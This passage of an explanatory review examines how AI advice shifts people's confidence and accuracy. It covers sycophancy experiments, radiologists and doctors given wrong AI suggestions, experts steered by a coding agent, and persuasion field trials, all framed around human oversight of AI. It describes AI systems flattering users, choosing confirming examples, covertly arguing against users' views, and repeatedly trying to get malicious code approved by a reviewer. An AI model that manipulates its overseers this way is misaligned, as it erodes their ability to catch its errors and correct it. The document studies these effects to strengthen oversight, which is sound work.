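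Debate can fail for a similar reason if the judge stops checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems, with one AI proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Three of the five model combinations met both conditions. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judges checked far less of the work themselves once a critic joined.

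## Experiments on how AI changes people's confidence

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in an AI's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. In the first puzzle experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the AI's advice. Some of the confidence an overseer reports may therefore come from the system she is checking. That confidence can help her tell good arguments from bad ones only if she also learned something as she gained it.

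### Confidence after an ordinary conversation

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether the state should tax foods high in saturated fat. The researchers had picked divisive questions that people answered with high confidence from a list of 20. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They then either discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph about each one, and answered again. The discussion partner or writer was a person for half of the participants and a GPT-4 bot with randomly assigned opinions for the other half, and participants knew which they had.

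| Group (50 people each) | Answers changed | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a bot | 19.2% | Significant |
| Chat with a person | 23.6% | Significant |
| Paragraphs by a bot | 18.4% | Not significant (*p* = 0.47) |
| Paragraphs by a person | 21.2% | Significant |

People who changed an answer gained about as much confidence as people who kept theirs. A reviewer could therefore feel surer after a chatbot talks them out of a correct answer. The gains were modest, though. In two smaller preliminary experiments, confidence rose by 0.89 points after chats with a bot and 0.62 after chats with a person.

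It isn't clear how much of this the conversations caused, because no group answered twice without an exchange in between, and the attitude experiments found that repeating an opinion can make people more certain of it. In their tests, Havin and Kleinman also treated each person's five answers as if they came from five different people, which makes the results look firmer than they are. Paragraphs written by people raised confidence too, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

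*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a better comparison group. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money and choosing how much to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then made their final decision immediately, and on others they spent two and a half to four minutes with a chatbot before deciding.

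On tasks with a correct answer, talking with the standard chatbot raised people's confidence in their decision by 0.14 standard deviations and their accuracy by 0.12. On tasks that depended on personal preferences, confidence rose by 0.12. AI can therefore make people both more confident and more accurate, but a rise in both averages doesn't establish that people are well calibrated. For example, if ten reviewers each become 10 percentage points more confident and one of them corrects a mistake, average accuracy also rises by 10 points, but the other nine have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

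### Agreement and flattery

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users, flatters them or avoids challenging them more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such endorsement affects people.

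In the first two experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute taken from an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Participants rated how far they were in the right on a seven-point scale. Those whose AI sided with them gave ratings 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Neither the tone of the reply (warm or machine-like) nor whether participants believed a person had written it significantly affected these judgments.

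These experiments had no neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The gap may therefore come partly from criticism making people less sure. The experiments also measured how sure people were, not how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is the nearest thing to a right answer, and agreeing replies moved people away from it.

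Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants rated their opinion on a political issue such as gun control and their certainty about it, then talked with a chatbot that affirmed or questioned their view. The control group chatted about cats and dogs. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones did the opposite. Although the paper's title mentions overconfidence, this result concerns how certain people were, not how well their certainty matched their accuracy.

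The third experiment separated the effects of a chatbot's facts from those of its praise. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's certainty, while praise accounted for their enjoyment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a similar pattern in attitudes to a voting system, where slanted information had a strong effect and a flattering tone had a smaller one. People who had already come across the voting system were less susceptible to both. An overseer who guards against flattery may therefore miss the greater danger of being given only facts that favour her answer.

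A more recent experiment found less difference between chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policies with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The default version had no special instructions. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions (*p* = 0.30). It fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version instructed to judge claims on their merits, compared with 3.6% for the default.

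With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in average confidence. The default model was also a poor neutral baseline, because it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions, where 50% would have been even-handed.

Sycophancy does not always push people's decisions further in the direction they were leaning. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the considerations that the standard chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but still left people's choices no further apart than if they had not chatted. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people's choices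 apart. The likely reason it didn't is that 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and some of those were new to the user.

### Confidence without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a task in which the AI's agreement gave people almost no new information. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another example from an AI.

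The groups differed in how the AI chose its examples, all of which were supposed to fit the true rule. If somebody guessed "numbers going up by two", the AI could confirm the guess with 8, 10, 12 or contradict it with 2, 8, 14.

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
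| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm whatever people guessed. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, and most of those who didn't find it presumably realised they hadn't.

The published changes in confidence allow a rough estimate of how overconfident people were. Confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at an average of at least 57. Everybody began with the same three numbers, so people with the ordinary chatbot probably started at about the same level. They would then have finished above 60, with only 6% of them right. However, the marking was strict, and "even numbers going up by two" counted as wrong although it contains the true rule. Also,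 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed.

Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly but misunderstands how the examples were chosen. Suppose the numbers run up to 20, and a participant thinks the rules "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Eight three-number sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second, if numbers can repeat and appear in any order. She then sees 8, 10, 12. If she assumes the AI drew this sequence at random from those that fit the true rule, its probability is 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. That likelihood ratio of 125 would raise her confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to over 99%. But an AI that picks examples to match her guess would be equally likely to show her this sequence under either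 rule, so the correct ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%.

They also prove that such conversations bring a population of these reasoners no closer to the truth on average. If a tenth of them start with the right guess, about a tenth end up sure of the right rule and the rest sure of a wrong one. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the process compounds. The user becomes more confident when the AI validates a hunch, proposes a bolder version, and has that validated too.

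Accuracy rose in the decision tasks but not in the rule game, perhaps because the chatbot provided different kinds of information. Someone estimating a tax bill can learn from a chatbot how tax bands work. In the rule game, the chatbot supplied only further examples, so what people learned from it depended almost entirely on how it chose them. Most oversight probably falls between the two, since a reviewer often needs information from the system but can't tell how the system selected it.

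### Overestimating the AI and oneself

Agreement also changes what people think of the chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted an AI's abilities 6% to 8% more when it sided with them, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Naveed and Fain compared people's trust in each version of their model with its accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. The version instructed to judge claims on their merits ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Yet people trusted the most accurate version less than the default (3.73 compared with 4.26 on a five-point scale), and trusted the default and the sycophantic version about equally. They had only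 discussed policies with the models, so they had little chance to notice which version was accurate. The result suggests that a pleasant conversation about opinions is a bad basis for trusting a system on facts. It doesn't show how much people overestimate the system's accuracy, because they weren't asked to estimate it.

There may be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which was already fairly agreeable.

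In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes of conversation can't have made them more intelligent, so the increase doesn't reflect a real improvement. An agreeable chatbot could likewise raise a reviewer's opinion of her own judgment, though these experiments didn't test anyone's performance on a task.

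Believing that one understands AI may not protect against being persuaded by it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, for which experts recommended setting money aside to cover risks. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked with an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher thought the assistant was less competent but relied on it more. The scenario had no correct answer, so relying on the assistant was not necessarily a mistake.

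### Whether the added confidence blocks correction

Suppose a reviewer is 60% confident that the water level in the canoe puzzle goes up, which is wrong. She tells a chatbot her answer, and it agrees. If she treats the chatbot as an independent adviser that is right 90% of the time, she will give its agreement a likelihood ratio of 9. Her odds will then rise from 1.5 to 13.5, which is 93% confidence. But if the chatbot would have agreed with either answer, the correct ratio is 1, and her confidence should stay at 60%.

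A colleague then explains the puzzle to her, using arguments that each have a likelihood ratio of 3. One argument would have changed her mind at 60% confidence, but at 93% it takes three. If she also has the full-strength version of the confidence-dependent bias that Rollwage and Fleming modelled, it takes 18.

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that AI can raise people's confidence. Rathje and colleagues showed that agreement raises certainty about opinions, and Batista and Griffiths showed that examples chosen to fit a guess can raise confidence in a wrong answer. None of these experiments tested whether people who had gained confidence this way were harder to correct.

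That last step is an inference, mainly from research on attitudes. Tormala and Petty found that people who became more certain after resisting a message were better at resisting later ones, but their certainty came from resisting rather than from hearing agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to apologise after an AI took their side, which shows that the added conviction affected their intentions. The study did not test how they would then respond to a good argument that they were wrong.

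Some evidence suggests the opposite. Many of the people whom an AI misled in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments were easy to correct, although they were first warned about deception, and a reviewer whose chatbot was merely agreeable would get no such warning. In the puzzle experiments, confidence made little difference to whether an AI could correct people who were wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' study, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after hearing from the assistant, despite the experts' earlier support. A group that heard from the assistant first might have shown whether people simply follow whoever spoke last, but the study did not include one.

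A direct test would take people with wrong answers and have an AI agree with a randomly chosen half of them. A second AI would then argue for the correct answer to everyone. If the added confidence blocks correction, beneficial updates should be rarer among the people the first AI agreed with. The test should also include people with right answers, because agreement could protect them against a later false argument. If agreement has both effects, a chatbot that agrees with everybody would reduce both harmful and beneficial updates, making every reviewer more like Ben in the earlier example, who was 95% confident in every answer.

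### Confidence before and after the AI's argument

Researchers and employers can record a reviewer's confidence before she sees the AI's output, afterwards, or both. Whether the earlier or later rating is a better guide depends on what the AI added.

Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions with 60% accuracy and reports 60% confidence. She then consults a system that is right 90% of the time, makes mistakes independently of hers, and answers without seeing her answer. They agree on 58% of questions, and she is right on 93% of those. If she raises her confidence to 93% when they agree, her new rating is accurate and more useful than the old one. If the system instead always agreed with her and she raised her confidence in the same way, she would report 93% on every question but still be right on only 60%. An organisation that accepted any verdict held with at least 90% confidence would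 then accept all of hers, including the 40% that are wrong. Her initial rating of 60% would have been accurate in both cases.

The confidence a reviewer records before consulting the system is therefore the better guide when the system knows her answer and tends to agree with it, when it may be arguing for an assigned side, or when she can't check what it tells her. It also shows how much independent support her judgment gives the system's answer. Her later rating is the better guide when the exchange gave her something she could verify. This may be why judges' high-confidence verdicts after a debate were more reliable than other verdicts, while a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer left judges worse calibrated.

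If a reviewer has changed her answer, her first confidence rating applies to her old answer and helps little in judging the new one. First ratings can also be badly wrong without AI influence, as they often were in the puzzle experiments. Recording both ratings would still reveal a large rise in confidence, and someone could then ask what new evidence the reviewer had seen.

Getting the system's answer before giving one's own should also help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the prepared opening message to the chatbot included which way the person was leaning. In its first reply, the standard chatbot was already 23 percentage points more likely to raise considerations that favoured that side.

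## Evidence from professionals and everyday use

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers judging questions outside their own work. Professionals such as radiologists and statisticians might be harder to mislead because they have years of training and know better where mistakes tend to occur. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can show doctors cases with known diagnoses and deliberately give them wrong suggestions. These studies usually record experience rather than confidence, but a new doctor can feel sure of a diagnosis that an experienced one doubts.

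### Experience and wrong advice in radiology

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

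| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the images wrong. General distrust of the AI does not seem to explain the difference, because when the suggestion was right, very experienced readers departed from it on 18% of images and inexperienced readers on 20%. This looks like the selective protection an overseer needs, but the figures don't show how each group would have rated the same images without suggestions, so experienced readers may just have been more accurate to begin with.

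In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how many times, out of 30 readings, each group rated these scans as unremarkable.

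| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 |

Experience protected readers here, even though the experienced readers had been no better than the others at clearing these scans on their own. They may have recognised the harmless variations in anatomy that the AI had mistaken for aneurysms, or they may have simply ignored the AI. Ignoring it was always right on these scans, so the figures fit either explanation. Each group probably had only three readers, which makes the result sensitive to individual habits.

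Experience doesn't always help this much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Giving the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect.

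### Doctors advised by language models

A language model can give a doctor reasons as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

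Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones in three cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The course evidently didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Part of the difference may also have arisen because the second group received less good advice, rather than because bad advice led it to abandon right answers.

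In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after advice, so harmful and beneficial changes can be counted directly. The 46 participants worked in dermatology, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after specialist training. For each of 16 questions, they first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, then gave their final answer.

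The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They gave up 23 of 521 right answers (4%) and corrected 110 of 215 wrong ones (51%). They gave up few right answers mainly because CORA was usually right, on about 88% of the questions for which this can be calculated. Doctors who had been right gave up their answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong, and doctors who had been wrong adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time when it was right.

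True advice therefore had a 29-percentage-point advantage over false advice, slightly more than the 24 points in the COVID-19 consultancies. But doctors rejected more than a third of the correct advice they needed. If they responded the same way to a system that always argued for a wrong answer, their accuracy would fall from 70.8% to about 46%.

Much depended on whether a doctor thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

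| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 65% | 8% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 77% | 34% |

The rates of harmful changes come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, doctors who saw support gave up right answers nearly as readily as wrong ones.

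Paying attention to the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. But these figures imply that right answers were only about 1.9 times as likely as wrong ones to appear supported, while wrong answers were about 3.6 times as likely as right ones to appear unsupported. A lack of apparent support was therefore stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than apparent support was that it was right. An experienced doctor who treats an apparently relevant source as settling the question will give it too much weight.

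Other trials report less harm, although low rates can be misleading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. Only 12 (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 cases, so a tenth of its errors led to such harm. The low overall rate is due more to the AI's accuracy than to the pathologists' resistance to its errors.

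Professionals also reject advice that would have helped them. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors rarely switched from correct to incorrect diagnoses, but sometimes failed to adopt correct suggestions. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. The doctors may have dismissed good advice because they were confident, but they may also have asked the wrong questions or missed the useful part of a reply. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record each doctor's confidence in the first diagnosis and which advice the doctor then rejected.

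### Experts who have not yet made up their minds

Medical cases usually have a correct diagnosis, but much expert work involves choosing between reasonable options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service for farms. Participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recommended whether to expand the service or end it.

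The analysis required four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible options. A coin toss that participants didn't know about determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. In an exploratory analysis, the four assigned options alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

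According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and those who always followed the agent were as sure of their final recommendation as everyone else. A manager who looked for undue influence by checking for hesitant recommendations would therefore have missed it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people. But the trial had only 50 participants, nearly a third of whom had worked in analysis for two years or less, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

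Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agent was also useful. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. A participant who saw the agent write good code had some reason to trust its opinion on methods, though an agent can code well and still judge methods badly.

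In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Confidence can only protect a judgment someone has already formed, and many of these experts hadn't formed one. In the puzzle and COVID-19 experiments, by contrast, everyone had to answer before hearing from the AI, so the results may overstate how much confidence protects reviewers at work, who often start by reading the system's answer. The study of AI-assisted diagnosis also found that doctors were more susceptible to wrong suggestions when the suggestions appeared early.

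Professionals' confidence can come from the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, their reasons varied and included the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A trainee who feels surer only because the AI agreed is relying on the AI rather than on new evidence from the image, such as a suspicious spot found on a second look.

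Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than general skill with the tools. In an analysis of Claude Code use, Anthropic found that experts in the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding skill mattered less. Experts may also have set the agent clearer or more manageable tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Still, experts plausibly recover from errors because they can tell when a result makes no sense, which would also help them against a misleading argument.

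### Whether persuasion carries over to everyday life

Professionals encounter AI arguments as part of their work, but ordinary users may never discuss a contested subject with a chatbot, or may leave when it starts to argue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly assigned participants to use either an unmodified chatbot or one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

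| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation about the policy had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. This doesn't show that openness makes an argument stronger, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody into a persuasive conversation.

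Sceptics of AI persuasion make much the same argument about attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that people in experiments have agreed to read long messages from an AI. He found little sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people targeted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that the laboratory effects are real but argues that it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

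Tadepalli's evidence from election results is weaker. He notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and still did worse than the polls had predicted. But many things affect an election, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Advertisements also can't answer objections, so this result is weak evidence about persuasion in conversations.

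The opposing case rests on effects beyond survey answers. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more real money for charity than professional fundraisers did. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended cutting back, and its advice altered how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty and understanding of economic concepts hardly changed, so AI can affect what people do without making them more confident or better informed.

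However, conversations don't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking with an AI, talking with a person or receiving no advice. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This may differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' result because a fundraiser always asks for more, while an adviser may recommend giving less. Cheung's result also suggests caution about studies that only ask people how convincing they found an AI.

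Both sides accept that a persuasive AI can sway people who listen to it. They disagree mainly about how often people will listen. Overseers have to listen as part of their job, so inattention gives them little protection. The open conversation in the field experiment resembles their situation more closely than the covert one, although it concerned a political opinion rather than work that could be checked. The covert result is still somewhat reassuring for a reviewer who uses a chatbot for other tasks, since occasional slanted remarks seem to have little effect even over two months.

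Simon's argument about settled views applies better to overseers, since a senior engineer may have firm opinions on how to write safe code. But those opinions may not cover the particular change she has to approve. Many people in the puzzle experiments also gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of.

An election campaign also has to shift many voters, whereas a system trying to get one piece of malicious code approved needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of fooling the reviewer, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. An overseer who is very hard to persuade on average can therefore still be insufficient protection against a system that can keep trying.

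### What observation cannot show

Records of everyday use could in principle show how often this happens, but they usually lack the necessary information. Tech Digest describes an analysis of more than 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which Anthropic and researchers from the University of Toronto found signs of "reality distortion" in about one in 1,300. A transcript may show that a user accepted a false claim, but it seldom shows whether she already believed it, how sure she was, or whether she checked it later. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists real cases in which people used AI for influence, such as extremist recruitment, but cautions that these cases don't show how effective it was.

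Workplace records also miss cases in which an overseer gives up a right answer, because the overseer ends up agreeing with the system. Suppose doctors review 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Alone, the doctors would be right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The AI will be wrong in 100 cases, and the doctors will initially be right in 80 of those. If they yield as often as Chanda and colleagues' doctors did when wrong advice contradicted them, they will give up about 28 right answers. A hospital that investigated only cases where the doctor and AI still disagreed at the end would find none of these 28. Its records would show agreement, probably with high confidence, and it would discover the errors only if the patients' illnesses later revealed them.

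Experience is also hard to interpret in such records. Senior staff often get the hardest cases, so they may appear to make more mistakes with AI even if they resist bad advice better. They may also be the only people who notice when the AI is wrong, so a department with more experts may record more errors. To separate these effects, an employer could have reviewers record their answer and confidence before they see the AI's output. It could also include cases with known answers, some where the AI's advice is right and some where it is wrong.
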